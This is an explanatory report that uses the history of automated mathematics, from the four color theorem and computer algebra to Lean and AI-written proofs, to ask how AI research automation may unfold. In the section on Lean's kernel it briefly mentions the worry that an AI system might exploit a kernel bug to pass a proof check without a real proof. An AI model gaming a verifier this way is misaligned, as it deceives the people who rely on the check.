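# What decades of automating mathematics suggest about how AI research automation will unfold

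## What research automation means and how mathematics is checked

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, which includes choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. AI companies already hand part of this work to their own models, and most forecasters expect that part to grow. They disagree about whether there will be a recognizable moment when AI takes over the research, or whether this will happen piece by piece with no obvious date.

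Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes slower paths that experts raised at a workshop in July 2025. In one, machines take over coding and experiments, but people remain the bottleneck because only they can devise new research programs. In another, progress keeps requiring new contributions from people. Forecasters' dates also differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege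 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2027 forecast, expected superintelligence within the next year.

Evidence from inside the AI companies may not settle this in advance. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain facts that seemed to count against its view. For example, one participant saw a bottleneck where another saw a source of future growth. Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because its automation has a longer record and has gone further than that of any other research field. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, as Ochigame (2023) recounts in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*. Seventy years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written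 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) calls mathematics "a preview" of what will happen to AI research. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees AI starting to automate proof but very little sign that it can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, without either ability. Ord and Patel can both be right, since finding a proof and asking a good question are different tasks.

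### The tasks of research

Economists who study automation also say that machines take over tasks rather than occupations, as Owen (2024) notes in *Automation of AI R&D*. An occupation can therefore keep its name while much of the work changes.

Mathematical research divides into six tasks: choosing a problem, forming a conjecture, finding an argument, calculating, checking and explaining. The study of prime numbers has examples of them all. Mathematicians chose the problem of how the primes are spread because it is difficult and many other questions depend on it. Gauss calculated by counting primes in large tables, and he conjectured from the counts that near a large number X, about one number in log X is prime. An argument for the conjecture came much later and used Riemann's zeta function, which did not appear in Gauss's tables. Other people then had to check the argument and explain it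 to those who would use it.

A computer can test a conjecture on an enormous number of cases, which is easy to confuse with finding an argument for it. Before 2026 computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for trillions of cases, but no mathematician took this for a proof. Ochigame gives the standard reason for caution, which is that a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. For example, a well-known formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below a given number. The estimate is too high in every table of primes, and the earliest known place where it is too low is near 10<sup>316</sup>, far beyond the reach of any table.

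AI research has a similar list: idea, code, experiment, evaluation and interpretation. Suppose a researcher has the idea that a change to a model's design might make training cheaper. The researcher writes the change into the training program, trains one model with it and one without, and measures both. The researcher then decides whether the difference is real, what caused it and what to try next. The eight researchers and engineers Owen interviewed described their work in much the same way, but also included communication and studying other people's work.

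| Task in mathematics | Nearest task in AI research |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Idea: choosing a research direction |
| Forming a conjecture | Idea: guessing that some change will improve a model |
| Finding an argument | Code: building what the guess describes |
| Calculating | Experiment: training and running models |
| Checking | Evaluation: measuring the result |
| Explaining | Interpretation: working out what the result means |

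The third row is the loosest match. A proof settles a conjecture, whereas working code only makes it possible to test a guess.

Two years ago, Owen's interviewees also predicted which tasks machines would take over first. Their reasons have held up better than the dates they predicted. They thought debugging would be easier to automate than interpreting results, partly because people can easily verify that a fix works, so an unreliable assistant does little harm. Debugging is a checkable task, meaning that someone can quickly and reliably score the result or judge it right or wrong. Mathematics has many such tasks, though making them checkable took a lot of work.

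### Ordinary proof and peer review

A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted statements to a new one. In principle the chain goes back to axioms, the basic assumptions of the subject, but published proofs rarely go that far. Authors leave out the steps they expect a specialist to be able to fill in, and readers accept the proof because they believe every missing step would be correct if someone wrote it out.

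Ochigame, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, traces two ideals of proof to Descartes and Leibniz. In Descartes's ideal, a reader studies a proof until they can hold all of it in mind at once. In Leibniz's, the author writes out every step so that anyone can check the proof mechanically, line by line. Modern mathematicians define a valid proof in Leibniz's way, but they mostly judge proofs by a weaker version of Descartes's ideal, in which they try to grasp the strategy and then follow the parts one at a time. A long, specialized proof is too much for one person to check even this way, so for each part mathematicians rely on the word of a small group of trusted experts.

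Checking in this sense is a social process. Referees read the paper for a journal, colleagues read the preprint, and the author answers objections in seminars. This can take years. Mathematicians accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only after a long effort to explain it. A claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, another problem about whole numbers, went through the same process and remained in dispute. The process is limited by the attention of people able to follow the argument.

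### Formal proof, proof assistants and the kernel

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a program can check every step. Formalization means translating an ordinary statement or proof into such a language. People, and now AI systems, write and check the result using software called a proof assistant. The first proof assistants appeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Lean matters most for recent events, together with Mathlib, its shared, human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems.

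Here is a small theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even. The symbol ∃ means "there exists".

```
theorem even_plus_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = a + a) (hn : ∃ b, n = b + b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = c + c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if *m* is some number *a* added to itself, and *n* is some number *b* added to itself, then *m* + *n* is also some number *c* added to itself. The last three lines prove this by taking *a* and *b* from the assumptions and using *a* + *b* as *c*. This leaves one equation to justify, (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), which `omega`, a helper program for whole-number arithmetic, proves.

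Lean then passes the finished proof to its kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as the small trusted component that has to check every proof. The kernel confirms that *a* + *b* is a number of the right kind, that each law of arithmetic applies where the proof uses it, and that the end result is exactly the promised equation. If the author had offered *a* + *b* + 1 instead, the check would fail. A fault in `omega` would not get a wrong proof accepted, because the kernel checks what `omega` produces as strictly as everything else. To trust a proof of millions of lines, a reader therefore only has to trust the kernel, which is a fairly small program.

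Small programs also have bugs, and during 2026 AI agents proved very good at finding them in Lean's kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes the addition of four separately built kernels, which let users check the same proof with several programs. One of the four, built by Breitner, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a kernel bug to avoid producing a real proof, but Breitner had not yet seen one try without being told to. Bugs outside the kernel can also let false proofs through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a false proof that Lean accepted because one step relied on the compiler, a part of Lean that careful users avoid trusting when they check proofs.

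No kernel can check whether a formal statement is the one people meant. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example, which states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that no natural numbers solve *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement compiles but is false. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would soon come to light. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is worse, because the kernel can then correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

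A person who knows Lean would spot the zero at a glance, but errors in formal statements of modern mathematics are rarely so easy to see. In November 2026 a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet contain, and somebody would have to read them before a proof could be trusted. Formal proof has moved human checking from the argument to the statement, which is usually far shorter.

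### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

Someone looking for a proof has to choose among many paths, while someone checking it follows only one. Asvin G. (2026) illustrates the difference in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* with a proof that has ten steps and a hundred choices at each step. Checking the proof means reading ten steps, but finding it could mean searching 100<sup>10</sup> possible paths, which would take a machine that tried a billion every second about three thousand years.

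Speed alone will not always close the gap, as a puzzle from the same essay shows. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Every arrangement fails, and each failure reveals almost nothing about the rest. No covering exists, because opposite corners have the same color, so the board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. A child can check this proof, but nobody will find it by moving dominoes about, because placing dominoes doesn't involve counting colors.

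Counterexamples show the same imbalance more clearly. The Jacobian conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, is that a map defined by polynomials has an inverse whenever a certain determinant, computed from its derivatives, is a non-zero constant. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that violates the conjecture, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. Checking such a map requires differentiating some polynomials, expanding a determinant and showing that no inverse exists, for instance by finding two points that the map sends to the same place. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and verifications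 in Lean also appeared.

Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. After Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the Xena post reports that an attempt to compile them ran out of memory, and that compilation succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is still far less effort than the centuries that went into finding a proof. Because checking is easy and reliable by comparison, a program can search by producing thousands of bad attempts, so long as it discards them and keeps the good one. No comparable check exists for choosing a problem. It may take decades to learn whether a question was worth asking, and even then mathematicians can disagree.

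### Milestones, gradual change and four questions

The first demonstration that a machine can do a task is a poor guide to when machines will take it over. The Logic Theorist found proofs in 1956, but 67 years later, in 2023, Ochigame knew of no important theorem whose first proof came from a deeply automated search with little human guidance.

In this report, a change is a *milestone* only if a whole task passes from people to machines, in ordinary practice, within a short period. A whole task is one on the list above, such as checking, rather than part of one. Ordinary practice means that researchers who had no part in building the tool use it routinely and would need a special reason to do the work themselves. The definition needs a numerical limit for "short" if it is to exclude anything. Three years is reasonable because it is roughly the length of a doctorate, so a student who began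 by learning to do the task by hand would finish after machines had taken it over.

Change is *gradual* if the transfer takes longer, or if machines start doing parts of the task at different times while people do the rest. The task share, the fraction of the work that machines do, then rises without any one year standing out.

Whether automation looks gradual or abrupt can depend on how much work one looks at. Lifland and colleagues' threshold concerns the whole occupation of AI researcher. An occupation might change gradually even if each of its tasks is automated quickly, because the tasks are automated at different times. It might also change slowly for years and then abruptly. If machines made nine tenths of the work instantaneous, the remaining tenth would still limit the whole to ten times its old speed until it was automated too.

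To compare one case with another, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. Which task did machines take over?
2. What did people still do?
3. Who checked the result?
4. How long did it take to get from the first demonstration to ordinary use?

It is easy to give a computer too much credit, either for a theorem when people devised the argument and the machine did the arithmetic, or for checking when a dozen experts spent a year confirming that it had checked the right thing. Dates also need care, because a paper or announcement usually fixes the month of the first demonstration, but ordinary use is harder to date. The best sign of ordinary use may be that authors no longer think the machine is worth mentioning.

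## The four color theorem, 1976 to 2005

The four color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map on a plane so that no two regions with a common border have the same color. Each region must be in one piece, and regions that meet only at a point may share a color. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while coloring a map of English counties. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976 using about 1,200 hours of computer time. It was the first time a famous theorem had been proved in a way that nobody could check without a computer.

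### Kempe's proof and its error

Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879 that stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. A different proof, published by Peter Guthrie Tait in 1880, also lasted eleven years. Both were short enough for any mathematician to read in full, yet readers missed the errors. Kempe's idea was still good, and Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, shows how much of it survives in the 1976 proof.

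Kempe supposed that some maps need five colors and considered one with the fewest possible countries, a *minimal counterexample*. Four colors are then enough for every smaller map. He could also assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner, and Euler's formula for maps then guarantees a country with at most five neighbors. Kempe removed that country, colored the rest with four colors, and tried to put it back. If this always worked, the minimal counterexample would need only four colors, a contradiction.

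A country with three neighbors is easy to put back, because one color is left over. Four neighbors may use up all the colors, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order. Kempe then followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbor. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbor, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbor blue, and red becomes free. If it does reach the blue neighbor, it separates the green neighbor from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbor frees green instead.

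When a country had five neighbors, Kempe made two color swaps at once. Heawood showed that one swap can disturb the chain the other depends on, leaving two adjacent countries the same color.

### How Appel and Haken's method works

Kempe's argument fails for a single five-sided country, but it works for some larger groups of countries. Mathematicians call a group of countries a *configuration*, and they call it *reducible* if it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample. They usually show this by proving that every four-coloring of the rest of the map extends to the configuration, either directly or after some of Kempe's swaps. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map that might be a minimal counterexample contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

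George Birkhoff found an early example of reducibility in 1913. His configuration has four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six countries. The ring can be colored in 31 ways, not counting those that only rename the colors. Sixteen of these colorings extend directly to the pentagons, and the other fifteen do so after color swaps. The test is routine, but the number of colorings grows quickly with the size of the ring. A ring of 12 countries has 22,144, and a ring of 14 has 199,291.

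Proving unavoidability requires a different technique, *discharging*, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented. Wilson illustrates it with Paul Wernicke's 1904 theorem that if every country in a map has at least five sides, some pentagon borders another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose a map breaks this rule.

1. Give each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*, so that a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12.
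2. Move one fifth of a unit from each pentagon to each of its five neighbors, all of which must have seven or more sides. Every pentagon now has charge 0, and the total is still 12.
3. No two pentagons touch, so a country with *k* sides borders at most *k*/2 of them and receives at most *k*/10. Its final charge is at most 6 − *k* + *k*/10, which is negative whenever *k* is 7 or more.

No country now has a positive charge, yet the charges add up to 12, which is impossible. The map therefore cannot exist. This shows that Wernicke's two pairs of countries are unavoidable, but nobody could show that they are reducible. Appel and Haken had to find rules for moving charge that gave an unavoidable set whose members were all reducible.

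### What people did and what the computer did

Haken, then a student, attended a 1948 lecture in which Heesch estimated that a proof might involve ten thousand configurations. Five hundred had already been checked, at a rate of about one a day. By 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher working with Heesch, had a computer program that tested one kind of reducibility.

The program soon exposed an error in its users' records. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration passed Dürre's test. Heesch recognized it from his list of configurations that had passed. Shimamoto asked for a recheck, and after 26 hours the computer showed that the configuration failed.

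Most researchers were collecting reducible configurations in the hope of assembling an unavoidable set from them. Haken, working with Appel, an experienced programmer, instead looked first for an unavoidable set whose members were likely to be reducible, and left most of the testing until later. They judged that likelihood by three features that Heesch had noticed in configurations that resisted reduction.

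From late 1972 Appel and Haken ran trial discharging rules on a computer, studied the output, and changed the rules or the program about every two weeks. They used the computer to help find a strategy as well as to do the final calculations. They later recalled that its approaches were often "far more clever than those we would have tried".

Late in 1975, Appel and Haken found that charge kept getting stuck behind rows of hexagons, and fixing this would have required completely rewriting their program. They did the final discharging by hand instead, which let them change a rule whenever they needed to. They ended with 487 rules and examined about 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged countries themselves.

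The computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using programs that Appel had developed with John Koch, a graduate student. If a test took more than 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 on a faster one, they abandoned the configuration and looked for replacements. They estimated that one person would need about five years to check the output for a single difficult configuration.

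Published counts of the configurations differ because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. Their preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. They then removed repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one from the list, and the version published in 1977 had 1,482. They later cut the list to 1,405. Some accounts, including the blog post *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, give an intermediate figure of 1,834. Appel saw no point in looking for the smallest possible set, since one configuration that took two hours to test was no improvement on twelve that took five minutes.

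### Checking and reception

Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month reading the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself. Repairing those fifty took five days. Haken found this reassuring, because it suggested that a faulty configuration could always be replaced without damaging the rest of the proof.

Appel and Haken helped choose their referees, who were also their best-informed rivals. Jean Mayer went through the discharging argument with Appel step by step. Frank Allaire, who had expected to finish his own proof within months, refereed the reducibility part. Other people recomputed reducibility with different programs on different computers. The discharging was harder to repeat, and years later nobody was known to have checked all of it independently. The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof later faced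 a similar problem on a larger scale.

In the early 1980s a rumor spread that the proof was wrong. Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, had checked about 40 percent of the unavoidability argument and found a mistake in the discharging, the part of the proof that people had done by hand. Haken took two weeks to correct the mistake.

Many mathematicians disliked the proof for reasons that had little to do with errors. When Haken presented it at a meeting in Toronto in 1976, the audience applauded politely. One head of department would not let him and Appel meet graduate students. Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true and made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had been about understanding, and that few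 people had doubted the result.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that calling the theorem proved changes the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians, he said, expect to be able to survey a proof, that is, to go through all of it themselves, and nobody can survey the reducibility calculations. People believe the results because they believe that a physical machine ran a suitable program correctly, which is the kind of evidence an experiment provides. He concluded that knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose followers come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem.

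Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is only a way to find out whether something is a proof, so a new way of finding out does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), accepted that the evidence was partly empirical but argued that this was not new, because anyone who relies on a long hand calculation also trusts a fallible process. Ted Swart, another of Appel and Haken's rivals, pointed out that computers, unlike people, do not get tired.

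The history of the problem supports Detlefsen and Luker's reply. Mathematicians could survey Kempe's proof, yet they wrongly accepted it for eleven years. The reply still leaves the practical question of how to tell whether a program is correct. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, notes that running the same code again is weak evidence because it cannot reveal a programmer's mistake, the most common cause of "computer" error.

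### The 1997 proof

In 1993, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to convince themselves that the theorem was true. They wrote in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) that the use of a computer "may be a necessary evil". They were more troubled by the part of the 1976 proof meant for checking by hand, which was extraordinarily complicated. They tried to read it, soon gave up, and spent a year developing their own proof by the same general method.

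Their unavoidable set has 633 configurations, and their discharging procedure has 32 rules. They wrote out the longest part of the unavoidability argument in about 13,000 lines. A person could check these one at a time, and a computer could check them all in about 20 minutes. The reducibility tests took about three hours on a workstation of the time. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote separate programs for both parts, ran them on two kinds of processor and found no discrepancies.

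Readers no longer had to trust a huge hand calculation that nobody had repeated, or code from a single team. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted the result immediately. The proof met the practical standard Ochigame describes for proofs by exhaustive computer search, which is that a reader understands the general strategy and the program that checked the cases.

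Readers still had to trust that the programs did what the paper described, and that the written argument joined the two parts correctly. The programs read the configurations from a file, while readers had to check a property of them by looking at printed drawings. Because the file and the drawings might not match, the computer also checked that property. The paper also used a "folklore" theorem, one that specialists regard as known, and left out its lengthy proof.

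### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, began in 2000 by testing how far formal proof had progressed. He and his collaborators used the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of the 1997 code was correct. They could only be sure they had stated correctness properly by formalizing the whole theorem. Gonthier dates the completion to 2005, while Wilson gives September 2004. The finished proof had about 60,000 lines.

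Writing out every reducibility calculation as a chain of logical steps would have been impractical, so Gonthier wrote a testing program inside Coq and proved once that any configuration it accepts is reducible. Coq could then run the program on each of the 633 configurations and treat the answers as proved. For one configuration, a two-line proof replaces an argument with 20 million cases.

The reducibility part, which had caused much philosophical trouble, was the easiest to formalize and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory took a few years. Mathematicians usually rely on pictures and folklore for basic facts about how regions fit together, but in Coq these facts must be proved formally.

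Once Coq had checked the whole proof, readers no longer had to trust the 1997 programs, the written argument or the folklore theorem. They still had to trust Coq's kernel (including the part that runs calculations), the hardware and the formal statement of the theorem. To judge the statement, a skeptic has to read about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

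### Which tasks changed hands

In 1976 computers took over a large amount of calculation, and at first relatives, referees and a student did the checking. In 1997 independent programs took over much of the checking, and by 2005 Coq had checked the entire argument for this one theorem. People still chose the problem, invented the method, wrote the programs and decided what the formal statement should be.

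How long the change took depends on whose work one counts. Specialists in map coloring moved reducibility testing from hand to machine between Dürre's program of 1965 and the mid-1970s, when several groups had algorithms for it. For mathematicians in general, there is no comparable date. The 1976 proof made computers admissible in proofs, but most problems do not break down into thousands of similar cases, and people working on them continued much as before. Formal checking was even further from ordinary use in 2005, since one theorem had taken an expert about five years. Under the three-year limit for a milestone, all of this counts as gradual change.

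Nobody has yet found a proof that people can follow without a computer. John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses only the simplest kind of reducibility, but needs about 2,800 configurations and more computer time than the 1997 proof. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues use more than 8,200 in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time* (2026), because they also wanted a fast method for coloring maps. Their programs run for a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores, and no proof assistant has checked the result. They say they need C++ because so large a calculation requires an efficient language, and that a formal check would require a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++.

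Carsten Thomassen, one of the authors, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it. A shorter list of configurations is unlikely to provide one. In the 1960s, Edward Moore constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or fewer countries. Any proof by Appel and Haken's method must therefore include at least one configuration with a ring of 12 or more countries, which means considering at least 22,144 colorings.

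## Computer algebra and automated search

Computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas as well as numbers, changed mathematicians' daily work far more than the proof of the four color theorem did, and caused much less argument. All mathematicians do algebra, but few ever work on a theorem that splits into thousands of cases. Corless, Norman and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* that such software has about a million dedicated users, and even more people use it occasionally.

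### Symbolic integration

The first programs to differentiate formulas date from 1953. Differentiation takes patience rather than skill, because a few fixed rules cover every case. Integration, the reverse operation, is harder because a student has to learn a set of tricks and guess which one will help.

For his 1961 doctorate under Marvin Minsky, James Slagle wrote SAINT, a program that made such guesses by search. It had 26 standard integrals with known answers, eight routine transformations and ten that helped only sometimes. The MIT lecture slides *The Spirit Of The Undertaking* work through the integral of *x*<sup>4</sup>/(1 − *x*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>5/2</sup>. Substituting *x* = sin *y* turns it into the integral of tan<sup>4</sup> *y*. SAINT then had three ways to continue, one of which leads to a much more complicated fraction. Another, substituting *z* = tan *y*, gives *z*<sup>4</sup>/(1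 + *z*<sup>2</sup>). This equals *z*<sup>2</sup> − 1 + 1/(1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>), and each of those terms is easy to integrate. Slagle reported in *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's final examinations, in an average of two minutes each.

Joel Moses redesigned SAINT as SIN, completed in 1967, which searched much less. SIN first tried one trick that solves many integrals. If that failed, it used the form of the problem to choose among 11 specialized methods, and its first choice was almost always right. It used general search only when those methods failed.

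At the end of the 1960s Robert Risch outlined an algorithm that finds antiderivatives without guessing. Given a function built from powers, exponentials, logarithms and the like, it either finds an antiderivative of the same kind or proves that none exists. Risch built on work by Joseph Liouville, who had shown in the nineteenth century that such an antiderivative can only take certain forms. For *x*e<sup>−*x*²</sup>, for example, the only possible form is *r*e<sup>−*x*²</sup>, where *r* is a polynomial or a ratio of polynomials. Setting the derivative of this form equal to the original function gives *r*′ − 2*xr* = *x*, which *r* = −1/2 solves.

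For e<sup>−*x*²</sup> on its own, the equation is *r*′ − 2*xr* = 1. If *r* is a polynomial, 2*xr* has a higher degree than *r*′, so nothing cancels its leading term and the left side cannot equal 1. If *r* has a denominator, differentiating raises the power of that denominator, and nothing cancels the resulting term. The function therefore has no antiderivative of the required kind. A student could never establish this by trying substitutions, but the algorithm can because it reduces the problem to solving an equation.

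The MIT slides describe Risch's method as provably correct, computationally demanding, and impossible for users to follow. Users can still check any antiderivative by differentiating it, but they have no equally simple check when the program reports that none exists. Programming the method took years, and researchers were still working out important parts in 1979. Richardson proved in 1969 that no algorithm can always tell whether an expression equals zero, even for expressions built from a short list of familiar functions, so simplification sometimes depends on rules of thumb.

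Macsyma grew out of this work at MIT and became publicly available in 1971. Martin and Fateman's *The MACSYMA System* lists limits, integration, solving equations and simplification among its abilities. In the first published use of a rival system, REDUCE, fifteen minutes of computer time replaced six months of human labor. Physicists used such programs for celestial mechanics, general relativity and quantum electrodynamics, where a calculation can fill many pages without requiring a new idea. Maple and Mathematica later became the most popular commercial systems.

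People still had to choose the problem, set up the equations and interpret the answer. The change was also gradual by the three-year standard. In the mid-1960s Carl Engelman, who created the MATHLAB system, wanted every user to have a fast-responding console beside the desk. Corless and colleagues estimate that this setup took at least another twenty to thirty years to become common.

### Proving identities with a certificate

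Work on sums changed in a similar way. In 1968, Donald Knuth asked readers of *The Art of Computer Programming* to develop programs that simplify sums of binomial coefficients. He rated the exercise 50, the rating he used for unsolved research problems. In *Rational Functions Certify Combinatorial Identities*, Wilf and Zeilberger (1990) showed that the proofs of many identities involving such sums can each be compressed into a single rational function, called a *certificate*.

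The binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The sum of these numbers over all *k* is 2<sup>*n*</sup>. In *WZ method demo*, Tesler (1999) uses a computer to find a certificate for this identity, and a reader can check the proof by hand.

1. Divide each term by the expected total, so that *F*(*n*, *k*) = C(*n*, *k*)/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The task is now to show that these terms add up to 1 for every *n*.
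2. The program returns the certificate *k*/(2(*k* − 1 − *n*)). Multiplying *F* by it and simplifying gives *G*(*n*, *k*) = −C(*n*, *k* − 1)/2<sup>*n*+1</sup>.
3. Check that *F*(*n* + 1, *k*) − *F*(*n*, *k*) = *G*(*n*, *k* + 1) − *G*(*n*, *k*). Multiplied by 2<sup>*n*+1</sup>, the left side is C(*n* + 1, *k*) − 2C(*n*, *k*). Pascal's rule, C(*n* + 1, *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* − 1), reduces this to C(*n*, *k* − 1) − C(*n*, *k*), which is also what the right side gives.
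4. Add the equation up over all *k*. On the right, each value of *G* appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is 0. The sum of the *F* terms is therefore the same for *n* + 1 as for *n*.
5. When *n* = 0 the only term is 1, so the sum is 1 for every *n*.

For example, when *n* is 3, the differences in step 3 are −1/16, −2/16, 0, 2/16 and 1/16, which add up to 0.

The hard part is finding *G*. The program does this with an algorithm by Bill Gosper that decides whether an expression is the difference between neighboring values of another expression of a suitable type. Sometimes no such *G* exists, as in Tesler's example, the sum of (−1)<sup>*k*</sup>C(*n*, *k*)C(3*k*, *n*), which equals (−3)<sup>*n*</sup>. In that case, a related algorithm finds an equation linking three successive values of the sum, which leads to a proof.

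*A=B* (Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger, 1997) compares these methods to ordinary arithmetic. Nobody bothers to prove that 3 × 3 = 9 by writing each 3 as 1 + 1 + 1 and regrouping, because one procedure settles every question of that type. In the book's foreword, Knuth describes trying the algorithm on a sum whose first values, 1, 8, 88 and 1088, suggested no pattern to him. In a few minutes it produced a rule for computing each value from the previous two, which let him rule out any simple formula. He didn't have to guess the answer first, so for this class of sums the computer had taken over some of the conjecturing as well as the proving.

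### General theorem provers

Newell and Simon, who developed the Logic Theorist with Clifford Shaw, wanted it to approach logic problems as people do, using rules of thumb that might miss a proof. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Later researchers gave up imitating people, as Dean and Naibo (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. In 1960 Hao Wang published a method certain to find a proof in the Logic Theorist's simple logic whenever one exists. In 1965 Alan Robinson introduced *resolution*, which needs only one rule of inference: from "*A* or *p*" and "*B* or not *p*", conclude "*A* or *B*". A program using resolution adds the negation of the desired theorem to the axioms and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

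If the theorem follows from the axioms, a complete search of this kind will eventually prove it. But the search can take far too long, because every new conclusion can combine with earlier ones to give more. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) identifies this explosion in the number of conclusions as the critical bottleneck for most symbolic methods.

### The Robbins conjecture

The best-known success of the general provers concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations define it. With + for "or" and *n* for "not", two of them allow terms joined by + to be reordered and regrouped freely, and the third is

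*n*(*n*(*x*) + *y*) + *n*(*n*(*x*) + *n*(*y*)) = *x*.

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a shorter equation could replace the third:

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

Neither man could prove it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many students and colleagues. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved by hand, with guidance from computer searches, that finding two elements *C* and *D* with *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*) would be enough.

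*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how the program EQP, developed at Argonne National Laboratory, completed the proof on October 10, 1996. EQP assumed that no such elements exist and searched for a contradiction. At each step it took two equations, found values for their variables that made one side of the first match part of the second, and replaced that part with the other side of the first. It simplified the new equations using the ones it already had and excluded any that exceeded a length limit.

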